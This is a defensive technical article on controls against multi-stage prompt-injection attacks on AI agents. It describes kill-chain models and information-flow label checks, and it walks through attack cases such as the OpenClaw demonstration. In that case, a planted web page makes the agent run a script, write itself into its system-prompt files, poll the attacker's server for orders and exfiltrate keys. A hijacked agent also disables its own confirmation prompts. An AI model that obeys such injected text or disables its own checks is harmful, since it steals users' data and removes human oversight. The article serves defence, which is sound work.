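# Controls against multi-stage attacks on AI agents: tool restrictions, permissions, segmentation, memory hardening and telemetry

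## How an attack on an AI agent runs in stages

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to complete a task, such as answering email, searching the web, editing files or running commands. Attackers plant text where an agent will read it. If the model follows the planted text, the attack can go on to misuse a tool, leave instructions in the agent's memory, open a channel for remote control and end in theft or damage. Security engineers call such a sequence a kill chain, because a defender may interrupt it at any stage. Several kinds of control act after the first stage has succeeded. They restrict which tool calls may run, narrow the agent's permissions, separate its components, protect its memory and record what it does. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE Corporation, lists these controls alongside the attack techniques they counter.

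### The parts of an agent

The model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and outputs a likely continuation. At each step, it can take into account only what fits in its context window. An agent's context window holds the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built or configured the agent), the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls and anything the agent has retrieved from memory.

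Ordinary software around the model assembles the context, passes it to the model and reads the output. If the output is a tool call, such as a request to fetch a web page or run a command, the software carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs an answer instead. The model therefore never opens a file or sends a message by itself. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, published in September 2025, likewise attributes the harm to what other software does with a model's outputs. Most of the controls depend on this separation, because a check in the surrounding software can stop an action whatever the model has output.

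An agent's credentials and memory also matter to an attacker. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens the agent uses to act on other services in the user's name. Memory is information that the software stores and feeds back into later inputs.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has all of these in one place. It runs on the user's computer and, according to Krebs on Security (2026), acts without waiting for a prompt. It came out in November 2025 and passed 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a few months. McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) examined it for the AI security company HiddenLayer in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* and found that it kept its keys and tokens in one plain-text file and the user's memories in another. For each new chat session, it built a system prompt from several workspace text files that both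 the user and the agent could edit. By default, it ran commands with access to the whole machine, outside any sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the files, network and resources running code can reach).

### Why a model follows planted text

In SQL injection, an older attack on websites, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never interprets it as one. Prompts have no such separation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to how a language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. The model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence.

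Developers try to separate trusted instructions from untrusted content by training models to rank the operator's instructions above anything in retrieved content, putting markers around untrusted passages, and running classifiers that look for attacks. David C accepts that these measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but he doubts they will ever prevent prompt injection as reliably as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. He compares the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to act on its behalf. A classical confused deputy can be fixed, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should put their effort into safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

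Even if a model resists nearly every injection in a test, it is not guaranteed to resist the next one, because an attacker can reword the text without limit.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override the operator's. NVIDIA notes that the damage then usually stays within the attacker's own session, though the method is useful for probing a system. It can still harm others when the agent controls something the user does not own. In November 2024, a user got Freysa, an agent controlling a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over about $47,000.

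In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker creates content that the agent will later retrieve, and doesn't need access to the agent itself. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it for interview. The instructions can also be hidden in a web page, calendar invitation, shared document, image or audio file. A single poisoned page can reach every user whose agent reads it, so attacking more users takes no extra effort.

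### Kill chains, old and new

The term kill chain comes from US military targeting doctrine, which divides an engagement into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In 2011, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin, applied the idea to computer intrusions and divided them into seven phases. The intruder researches a target (reconnaissance), couples malicious code with an exploit (weaponization), gets the package to the target (delivery), triggers the code (exploitation), installs a backdoor (installation) and opens a channel to an outside server (command and control). Only then can the intruder copy data, do damage or move on to other machines (actions on objectives).

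Their central claim is that "just one mitigation" breaks the chain, since the intruder has to get through every phase. They illustrate it with three attempts by the same attacker over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and find a previously unknown exploit when they examine the attempt. In March the attacker returns with the same exploit in new packaging and over new infrastructure. The defences that worked in December miss it, but another mitigation stops the attack. By June the defenders have cover at every phase from weaponization to command and control. A single control is enough only until the attacker changes methods in the phase it guards. When several phases are covered, the attacker has to change methods in all of them at once, which takes far more effort.

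Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, rebuilt the model for applications that contain a language model. Promptware is their word for an input, whether text, image or audio, that turns the model inside an application to the purposes of malware. They describe seven stages:

1. Initial access. The attacker's text enters the model's context through direct or indirect prompt injection.
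2. Privilege escalation. The text gets the model past its safety training or the operator's restrictions, for which the common word is jailbreaking. An attack can do without this stage if the model would perform the requested action anyway.
3. Reconnaissance. The injected text has the model list what the application can reach, such as files, other agents, databases and a command line, and the attack proceeds accordingly.
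4. Persistence. The planted instructions survive beyond the current run or session, in the agent's own memory or in a document or email that it will retrieve again.
5. Command and control. The agent keeps fetching fresh instructions from the attacker over the internet.
6. Lateral movement. The attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or machines.
7. Actions on objective. The attacker gets the result, for instance stolen data, a fraudulent payment, a physical effect through a smart-home device, or code running on the victim's machine.

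*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), an essay for the website Lawfare, illustrates these stages with a 2025 attack on Google's assistant that went through five of them. The attackers put a prompt in the title of a calendar invitation. They worded it so that the model would act on it later in the conversation, which got around a restriction. The invitation stayed in the user's calendar, where the assistant would find it again. The prompt made the assistant open Zoom, which then streamed video of a user who had only asked about upcoming meetings. The attack involved no reconnaissance by the prompt and no remote control.

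As this example suggests, the stages are less fixed than those of 2011. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip stages, merge them or run several at once. Reconnaissance is unnecessary when the attacker has written the prompt for one known application. Only command and control requires persistence. This weakens the older claim that a single mitigation suffices, because a mitigation breaks the chain only if it blocks a stage that the attack uses. For example, a control on an agent's memory does not stop an attack that steals the data in its first run.

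NVIDIA's version has five stages. In recon, the attacker works out how outside data reaches the model and which tools, guardrails and kinds of memory the application has. In poison, the attacker places the malicious input. In hijack, the model ingests that input and its output starts to serve the attacker. In persist, the attacker's influence carries over into later sessions. In impact, an output triggers a real action, such as a payment or a file change. For agents, NVIDIA adds a loop called iterate/pivot, in which the attacker poisons more data sources, rewrites the agent's goals or has it fetch new directives on each round. The three models correspond roughly as follows.

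| What happens | Lockheed Martin (2011) | Promptware (2026) | NVIDIA (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker studies the target from outside | Reconnaissance | No stage | Recon |
| Malicious input reaches the system | Weaponization, delivery | Initial access | Poison |
| Input takes effect | Exploitation | Privilege escalation, where needed | Hijack |
| Attack surveys the system from inside | No stage | Reconnaissance | No stage |
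| Foothold lasts | Installation | Persistence | Persist |
| Attacker sends new orders | Command and control | Command and control | Iterate/pivot |
| Attack spreads | Actions on objectives | Lateral movement | Iterate/pivot |
| Attacker gets the result | Actions on objectives | Actions on objective | Impact |

Two words in the table have different meanings in different sources. One is "reconnaissance". In the NVIDIA and Lockheed Martin models, a person does it before entry, and the remedies are to limit access, trim error messages and watch for probing. In the promptware model, it happens after entry, and the planted prompt uses the victim's own model to carry it out. Trimming error messages does little there, because the danger depends on how much the model can find out about the tools and data around it. ATLAS uses separate terms for the two activities, "reconnaissance" for the planning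 before entry and "discovery" for the survey from inside.

The other is privilege escalation. Brodt and colleagues use it to mean jailbreaking, where the privilege is the model's readiness to do something it would otherwise refuse. In ATLAS the term keeps its traditional meaning of gaining higher permissions on a system or network, such as administrator rights or a way out of a container onto the host machine. Jailbreaking a model does not by itself give it access to more files, and an attacker who takes over an agent that already has full system access needs no escalation in the ATLAS sense.

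### How far attacks have travelled along the chain

Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 incidents and published studies, dated February 2023 to January 2026, by the number of stages each attack went through.

| Stages passed through | Cases in 2023 | Cases in 2024 | Cases from 2025 to January 2026 | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Three | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Four | none | 4 | 9 | 13 |
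| Five | none | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Six or seven | none | none | none | none |
| Any number | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |

By this count, 22 cases reached four or more stages, and none went beyond five. The paper's abstract gives the figure as "at least twenty-one", but the table is more reliable because its rows add up and match the list of individual cases.

The growth came from persistence and lateral movement, in the middle of the chain. None of the three cases from 2023 involved either, but of the 21 most recent, twelve had persistence and eight had lateral movement. Remote control through the model itself stayed rare, with one case using ChatGPT's memory in October 2024 and another using Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. Several more attacks obtained remote control by running code on the machine and then installing conventional malware, after which the language model played no part. Reconnaissance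 by the prompt occurred once.

The trend may not reflect a change in what attackers do, because the table lists prominent cases rather than a representative sample. Most are demonstrations by security researchers, who have good reason to try longer chains once short ones are no longer new. The baseline for 2023 also rests on only three cases. Agents changed over the period too, as vendors gave them memory, more tools and command lines, and an attack cannot persist in an application that stores nothing. Still, the cases show that attacks of four and five stages work against widely used products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's assistant and the coding tool Cursor.

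A short attack chain can do as much harm as a long one. The Freysa theft had only three stages, and the attacker stole real money. Short chains are also harder to defend against in one respect, because they leave fewer places to intervene between the injection and the loss.

### One attack from start to finish

On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four OpenClaw cases from the preceding two weeks: control panels left open to the internet, a poisoned add-on, a malicious link that took over the machine with one click, and a HiddenLayer demonstration listed in ATLAS as case study AML.CS0051. The HiddenLayer case is the most useful for studying controls because the attack starts with only a web page and progresses to remote control.

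A user asks OpenClaw to summarise a web page. The agent's web tool fetches the page, and its text, which includes an indirect prompt injection, enters the context. The injection imitates the markers OpenClaw uses to separate user messages, tool results and the model's own reasoning, so part of it looks like reasoning the model has already done. The model then outputs a call to the command-line tool. OpenClaw runs the command without asking the user, and the command downloads and executes a script from the researchers' server.

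The researchers could now run any code on the machine, but they went on to show what else the design allowed. Their script added instructions to one of the text files from which OpenClaw builds its system prompt, so every new session included them. Following these instructions, the agent checked a page on the researchers' server every 30 minutes, or whenever the user greeted it, and carried out any tasks it found there. The researchers could give the agent new tasks at any time by editing that page. In one run, they had it send them all the API keys and tokens that the user had stored.

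In Brodt and colleagues' terms, the demonstration has five stages: initial access, privilege escalation (the imitated reasoning), persistence, command and control, and an action on objective. The longest chains in their table also have five stages, but the table was compiled too early to include this one. The demonstration would also be a third instance of remote control through the model itself. ATLAS classes the imitated reasoning as defence evasion instead, an example of the mismatch over privilege escalation.

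McCauley and colleagues attribute the result to design decisions, each of which corresponds to a step in the chain. The model alone decided whether to run a command, with no approval step or sandbox between that decision and the operating system. The agent could write to the files that made up its own system prompt, which broke an old security rule that a system should not be able to modify the instructions it is executing. The keys were stored unencrypted where any command could read them. OpenClaw put markers around some untrusted content, but the researchers easily bypassed them.

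This demonstration used an agent with weak default settings and needed a user to point the agent at the researchers' page. It does not show how often such attacks succeed in practice, but it does show how much depends on the first command. That command took the attacker from having only text in a context window to running code on an unprotected machine. The attacker then no longer needed the agent and could have installed ordinary malware instead, in which case controls on memory or later tool calls would have come too late.

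### The controls that ATLAS names

Eight mitigations in ATLAS apply directly to this kind of attack chain, and MITRE matched most of them to techniques in the OpenClaw investigation. The descriptions below use the wording of the July 2026 release.

- Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data: once untrusted data has entered the model's context, the system blocks automatic tool calls or asks the user to confirm them, depending on what the action could do.
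- Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions: a person approves actions before the agent takes them, with closer scrutiny where the consequences are graver.
- Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration: an agent with elevated rights, or with several users, gets only the permissions that its role and its designated task require.
- Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration: an agent that acts for one person works with rights delegated from that person's account and never holds rights that the person lacks.
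- AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration: a tool that several agents share takes on the identity and the restrictions of whichever agent is calling it.
- Segmentation of AI Agent Components: containers, sandboxes and limits on the rate of tool calls keep a compromise of one component from reaching the others.
- Memory Hardening: the system controls who may write to stored memory, records where each entry came from and keeps earlier versions to fall back on.
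- AI Telemetry Logging: the system records inputs, outputs, intermediate steps, tool use, data access and the agent's identity, so that defenders can detect an attack and limit its effects.

### How researchers measure a control

These descriptions set out what a control should do but give no figures for how well it works. Researchers use benchmarks to measure that. A widely used one is AgentDojo, which a group at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs published in 2024. It provides simulated applications, including an office workspace and a bank, along with ordinary user tasks and attacker's goals. Each security test pairs a task with a goal. For example, the agent might have to pay a bill from an invoice whose text contains an injection intended to send money to another account. After the run, a program checks the state of the simulated application to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether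 it sent money to the other account.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the control in place. Researchers measure utility with no attack under way, and often again during attacks, because an injection may derail a task without achieving anything for the attacker.

Attack success rate and task completion rate need to be read together. An agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Suppose an undefended agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, and 40 of 100 attacks on it succeed. If a control lowers those figures to 70 and 2, it cuts successful attacks by 95 percent, but the agent also completes one-eighth fewer tasks. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the agent can access.

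A low attack success rate can understate the risk for two reasons. First, it covers only the attacks in the test. An attacker who studies the control and rewrites the attack text may succeed more often, so the rate measured on fixed attacks is closer to a minimum than a maximum. Second, attackers can try again. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1 percent, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

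AgentDojo also tests one task at a time. Its attack success rate measures how often an injection leads to a harmful tool call within a single run, which in the OpenClaw case corresponds to the path from the web page to the first command. It does not cover a memory that stays poisoned for weeks or an agent that checks a stranger's server every half hour.

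## Blocking tool calls that rest on untrusted data

A check between the web page and the first command would have stopped HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw. The ATLAS control for this point is Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data. The software around the model records where each piece of text in the context came from. When the model requests a tool call, the software compares that record with a rule for the tool, then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user. The software treats all untrusted text as a possible injection, without trying to recognise actual ones, and limits what the agent can do after reading it.

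In its OpenClaw investigation, MITRE matched this control to techniques for injection, at the start of the attack chain, and for stealing or destroying data through the agent's tools, at the end. It did not match the control to persistence. But writing to a memory file is also a tool call, so the same check could stop an agent that has just read a web page from editing its own instructions.

### Two rules for the whole agent

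In the coarsest version, which needs no record-keeping, a designer lists what the agent can do and removes a capability if the combination is dangerous. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the best-known combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can take in an attacker's instructions, gather the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft.

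*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the example of an email assistant that has the full trifecta because it reads mail from strangers, searches the inbox and sends mail. Its operator can restrict it to mail from trusted senders, give it access to less of the inbox or let it send mail only to approved addresses. Each restriction makes the assistant less useful but lowers the risk that a hidden instruction in a stranger's email leads it to forward private messages.

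In October 2025 Meta broadened the idea into the Agents Rule of Two. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, summarises the rule as saying that an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted inputs, access sensitive systems and change state externally. Because the rule replaces "communicate" with "change state", it forbids some agents that pass Willison's test, such as one that reads customers' complaints and can issue refunds but has no private data and no way to send a message. A planted complaint could still make that agent pay out money.

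Even the Rule of Two permits some attacks. An agent that reads strangers' emails and searches company records, but takes no action, satisfies the rule and can still mislead its user. MITRE records a 2024 exercise in which the security company Zenity emailed false bank details to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot presented the false ones with a reference that made them look reliable. The attack did not require Copilot to change state, because the user would make the transfer.

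Designers can also miscount the capabilities, because an agent has more ways to communicate than its list of tools shows. MITRE's catalogue includes a 2023 demonstration in which Google's Bard leaked a conversation without using an email tool. Injected text made Bard display an image whose web address contained the conversation, and fetching the image sent the conversation to the attacker's script. Any web request can carry data out this way, including one that only reads a page.

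Both rules apply to the whole agent, regardless of its task. They would forbid an agent from ever combining web search, private files and email, even though a user may want it to search the web for one task and email a file for another. A finer check depends on what the agent has read so far and the specific call it is about to make.

### Labels on data and a rule for each tool

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that computer scientists have used since the 1970s to track how data moves through a program. The paper presents Microsoft's FIDES, a system that attaches a label to every message, tool result and tool argument. Each label shows whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U) and lists the people who may read it.

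When data from two sources mixes, the result takes the stricter label on both counts. If one source has the label (t₁, R₁) and the other (t₂, R₂), where R stands for the set of permitted readers, the combination is

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t, R₁ ∩ R₂), where t is T if t₁ and t₂ are both T, and U otherwise.

A context is only as trusted as its least trusted input, and only people allowed to read every part of it may read the whole. The software cannot determine which words in the context influenced the model's output, so it gives all output, including the arguments of tool calls, the label of the entire context.

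Before the call runs, the software applies one or both of two tests.

- Trusted action: the context in which the model chose the call, and every argument that the tool's rule names, must have the label T.
- Permitted flow: everyone who will receive the data must be among its permitted readers. If the recipients are the set Q and the data has readers R, the test is Q ⊆ R.

Both are cases of a general condition. The context has label ℓ, and the i-th argument has label ℓᵢ. The strictest labels that the tool accepts for them are π and πᵢ, respectively. The call passes if ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i, where x ⊑ y means that x is no more restrictive than y.

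Suppose Anna asks her agent to compare a supplier's web page with a contract that only she and her colleague Ben may read. At the start, the context contains only her request and the operator's instructions, and its label is (T, everyone). The agent fetches the page, which anyone could have written and anyone may read, so the context becomes (U, everyone). The agent then opens the contract, labelled (T, {Anna, Ben}), and the context becomes (U, {Anna, Ben}).

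The page contains an injection, and the model makes a tool call to email the contract to an outside address. The call fails the trusted-action test because the context is labeled U, and it fails the permitted-flow test because the recipient is neither Anna nor Ben. The software blocks the email or asks Anna about it. Imitating OpenClaw's internal markers, as HiddenLayer's page did, would not have changed this outcome, because the software sets the label from the source of the text, regardless of its content.

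An operator can require a call to pass both tests or only one, and the choice matters when the circumstances are less clear-cut.

| What has happened | Trusted action | Permitted flow | If both tests must pass | If either test is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent read the page, emails contract to a stranger | Fails | Fails | Stop | Stop |
| Agent read the page, emails contract to Ben | Fails | Passes | Stop | Run |
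| Agent read only trusted data, emails contract to Anna's lawyer | Passes | Fails | Stop | Run |
| Agent read only trusted data, emails contract to Ben | Passes | Passes | Run | Run |

The lawyer's case is the reason for accepting either test. The lawyer is not on the list of readers, but no untrusted text has influenced the agent, so the software presumes that Anna meant to share the file. Ben's case shows the drawback. After reading the page, the agent may write to Ben without asking, and an attacker could use that to send him their own text. If Ben also has an agent that reads his mail, the injection has reached a second victim, even though no secret has leaked.

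The scheme depends on correct labels, which a small program around each tool assigns. For example, the program might treat every email body as untrusted but trust a sender's address that the mail server has authenticated. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if AgentDojo placed an injection in that kind of field. This tests the rule cleanly, but a real operator doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear.

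### What the check stops and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals across an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. Their attack text names the exact tools the agent has. They used GPT-4o and averaged the figures over five runs.

Against an agent with no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. When the researchers let the model choose at the outset which tools a task needed and removed the rest, 20 succeeded. With the label check in force, none did. AgentDojo's scoring program still counted a few successes, but the researchers inspected these by hand and rejected them. Some were calls that the check had blocked, some were actions that the rules allowed, and some had altered only the text of an answer. The zero therefore covers only forbidden actions, and an attack like the one on Copilot, which misleads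 the reader without triggering a tool call, would not be counted.

Agents complete fewer legitimate tasks when these tool calls are blocked. Each figure below is the percentage of tasks completed with no attack, and the mean weights the four environments equally.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Label check alone | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
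| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The plain label check halves the number of completed tasks. Once the agent reads a single untrusted item, its entire context becomes untrusted, or "tainted" in security terms, and stays that way. An agent that reads one incoming email can no longer schedule a payment, change a setting or do anything else that requires a trusted context, even if the email is unrelated to the task. Travel tasks avoid this loss because most of their tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks.

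### Hiding untrusted text from the model

FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by keeping untrusted text out of the context. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, the software stores the data and gives the model only a name for it, such as "email 1, body". The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents when the call runs. If the user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the model can do so without their text entering its context. The decision to send then rests only on trusted data, although the message contains untrusted text.

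Many tasks require a model to read untrusted data. For these, FIDES uses a second, quarantined model with no tools, based on Willison's earlier "dual LLM" design. The main model can call it to summarise a stored email, and the summary goes into another hidden variable. An injection can still spoil the summary, for instance by making it blank, but it cannot determine the next tool call.

Tasks are hardest when the next step depends on the content of untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the agent to add a meeting request to the calendar if there is one in the inbox. The main model can't choose the next step without finding out whether a request exists. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record that restriction in the label. An operator may decide that one bit is too little to carry an injection and allow the calendar call. The AgentDojo tests did not use this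 feature. Without it, the main model has to open the variable, which taints the context as before.

Such tasks make up only 5 percent of the workspace environment but about 43 percent of banking and Slack, which limits what hiding can achieve there. Other failures came from the model, GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or read data it did not need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoner, completion in the travel environment rose from 41 to 68 percent. Both models are old by now, so the figures are more useful for comparing how much each design reduces task completion than for predicting what a current agent would complete.

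Hiding untrusted data in variables doesn't replace checking tool calls. With the variables in place but enforcement switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and acting on its contents. Enforcement controls the data that a call sends, but an attacker who can watch the order of the calls may still infer something from the agent's choices. CaMeL, a related design, goes further and fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted.

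### Counting only the text that a call depends on

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, reduce the taint in another way. Most of what sits in a context has no bearing on the next step. If the agent read a restaurant review an hour ago and the user now asks it to pay the rent, the review should not count against the payment. Before each step, their system goes through the following sequence:

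1. A screener estimates which parts of the context the next step needs.
2. The software combines the labels of those parts only.
3. It blanks out everything in the context with a label stricter than the result.
4. The model produces its next tool call from what remains.
5. The software checks the call against the tool's rule and asks the user if it fails.

The third step makes the method safe. The screener is a model and will make mistakes, but the rule still holds when it does. If the screener wrongly leaves out an untrusted passage, the agent loses that information but also cannot follow any instructions in it. Wrongly including an untrusted passage makes the label untrusted, which delays the agent while the user answers an unnecessary question.

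Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One prompts a language model to name the relevant passages. The other runs a small open model over the same text and measures how strongly each passage affects the output. They tested both on AgentDojo's 629 pairings of task and attack, with GPT-4o as the agent. Every doubtful call was refused because no user was present to approve it. The system stopped every attack that broke its rules. One workspace attack did not break the rules because the injection was in text that the user had written, which was labeled "trusted".

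Without attacks, the agent completed 10 percent fewer tasks with the first screener and 7.4 percent fewer with the second. Slack was again the worst environment, at 22 and 33 percent of tasks completed. Its tasks often require the agent to read an outside website and act on it or post a summary to a channel. Zhong and colleagues consider these tasks unsafe without a user's consent, because such a post could spread an injection "like a virus". On the banking tasks, screening also roughly doubled the running time and the number of tokens.

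### Commands with unpredictable effects

An email tool has a field for the recipient, so the software can check before the call where the data will go. A command-line tool, the only tool OpenClaw's attackers needed, has no such field. One short command may start other programs, read hundreds of files and contact a server, and nobody can work out all its effects from its text.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends the label check to commands by observing them as they run. The system, built mostly by Microsoft researchers, starts each command with the label of the agent's context and makes the label stricter whenever the command reads a file or receives data from the network. It holds file changes in a separate layer until the command has finished and the check has passed. It has to check network requests before they are sent, because data can't be taken back once a server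 has received it. The system also stores the label with each file, so a later session that opens the file inherits the label.

The test used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office-style tasks, 19 attacks on those tasks and the 89 command-line tasks of a public benchmark, Terminal-Bench. Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled the model's output as soon as an injection reached its input. A low attack success rate therefore does not depend on the model's own resistance. Cleverer wording would not raise the rate either, which answers the usual objection to rates measured on a fixed set of attacks. The results for the office-style tasks were as follows.

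| Agent | Tasks completed, user approves doubtful calls | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, doubtful calls not referred to a user | Attacks that succeed with no user involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Coarse labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

With no user involved, the agent without labels ran its doubtful calls, while the other two blocked them. The agent with coarse labels treated the output of every command as both untrusted and secret, which is safe but blocks much harmless work. It completed 21.3 percent of Terminal-Bench tasks with no user involved, compared with 61.8 percent for Flowsh.

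The office-style results also support the idea of the lethal trifecta. Flowsh completed all 24 runs without help when a task involved only trusted data, or untrusted data but nothing confidential. When a task combined untrusted and confidential data, it completed 6 of 27 runs without help and 21 of 27 when a user was available to approve calls. Better tracking removes most of the false alarms on tasks outside the trifecta, but tasks within it mostly still need a person.

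Flowsh made the agent 17 to 34 percent slower. It can still block a harmless command because it keeps one label for the whole command. If a program reads a secret file and then contacts a server, Flowsh treats the request as possibly containing the secret.

### Asking the user

If a system asks a person to approve calls that fail a check, instead of refusing them, the labels determine which calls that person must review. Without labels, an agent must ask before every action that could cause harm. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, reads without asking but asks before other tool calls, and OpenAI's custom GPTs asked before every call when Zhong and colleagues wrote their paper.

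*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how many approvals labels save, counted over all the AgentDojo tasks an agent completed. An agent using OpenAI's o3-mini would need about 48 approvals if it asked before every consequential call, 32 with a plain label check and 19 with FIDES. It finished 24, 36 and 50 percent of tasks, respectively, without asking for approval. The paper's own system, Prudentia, reached 59 percent by telling the model the rules, so that it could plan around them and avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily.

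Prudentia also lets the agent ask the user to vouch for untrusted data, which then counts as trusted. Suppose an email from a colleague lists ten jobs. Normally, reading it would make the context untrusted, and the user would have to approve ten calls. If the user vouches for the email instead, they are interrupted only once. But that one decision is harder, because the user has to judge whether the whole email is free of planted instructions, including any hidden from view. If they wrongly vouch for it, every call that follows can go ahead without approval.

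Some tool calls should require human confirmation even when the data behind them is labelled trusted, because a model can misread a request or invent a fact without any attacker involved. ATLAS advises operators to consider always asking for confirmation before an action with grave consequences. For the most serious systems, it suggests approval from several people in different organisations.

All of these designs rely on users reading the question, and people often do not. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve about 93 percent of the permission requests in its coding agent, Claude Code. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Stronger evidence is the finding that users pay less attention as requests accumulate. The Frontier Model Forum warns that when people click through such requests, their approvals may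 create only an illusion of oversight.

The published tests do not cover this problem. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would stop every harmful call, as did Kim and colleagues in their tests with approval. Under that assumption, even the agent with no labels stopped every attack. The labels reduced the number of questions, so the case for them rests on the expectation that people take more care over a few questions than over many. Encouragingly, in 39 of 45 attack runs, the first question Flowsh showed the user concerned the attack itself, so no harmless requests had come before it. Whether real users would then refuse remains untested, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

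What an approval request shows the user also matters. In one example from Kolluri and colleagues, a user asks the agent to compare a project with published papers, and one paper contains a planted instruction to install a comparison tool. An ordinary approval request shows a command that seems to do what the user asked for. Flowsh can report that the command would overwrite protected files and send a confidential document to an outside server. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing the labels and the origin of the data, because an attacker can influence the agent's description of a call but not its label.

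The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests. In one of the OpenClaw cases that MITRE investigated, an attacker who had taken over the agent could change its configuration so that it stopped asking for confirmation. McKerchar recommends approving requests outside the agent, with a fingerprint or a passkey, and making each approval valid for only one request. He would let frequent, safe actions run unattended and require approval only for rare, irreversible ones.

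### Agents in use in 2026

Few products appear to have adopted the fine-grained check. McKerchar found in 2026 that no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM design that FIDES builds on. Label checks existed mainly as research prototypes and open-source components. Microsoft has published one such component, fides-gateway, which Kim and colleagues used to label data returned by outside tools.

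Developers did ship coarser restrictions based on the same reasoning. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some offer a "logged out" mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials, which removes much of the private data from the trifecta. Some also stop an agent from automatically opening any web address that is not already in a public index. To smuggle data out in an address, an attacker has to make up a new one, which the filter rejects.

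Vendors turned to models rather than labels for approvals. Kim and colleagues cite features from Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI in which a model decides whether a call may run without asking the user. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, noted that Anthropic had made Claude Code's auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A model that reviews calls needs no labels and spares the user most approval requests. But it can make mistakes, so it lowers the chance of a harmful call without ruling one out.

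## Fixing the plan before untrusted data is read

A model that reads planted instructions may follow them, and a label check only limits what the model can do afterwards. Other designs keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools, so an attacker can't change that choice by rewording a web page or email. But the model then has to plan work on material it cannot see.

### Plans made from the request alone

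In plan-then-execute, the simplest such design, the model lists every tool call from the user's request alone, before the agent fetches anything. Ordinary software then runs the list. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can read and write a user's calendar and email. The user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email John Doe's address, with the body left blank until the calendar has been read.

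An attacker can hide an instruction in a calendar invitation sent to the user. The instruction cannot add a third call or change the recipient, because the plan fixed both before any model read the invitation, but it can still change the body of the email. Security engineers call this protection control-flow integrity, meaning that outsiders cannot choose which operations run, although they may alter the data that passes through them.

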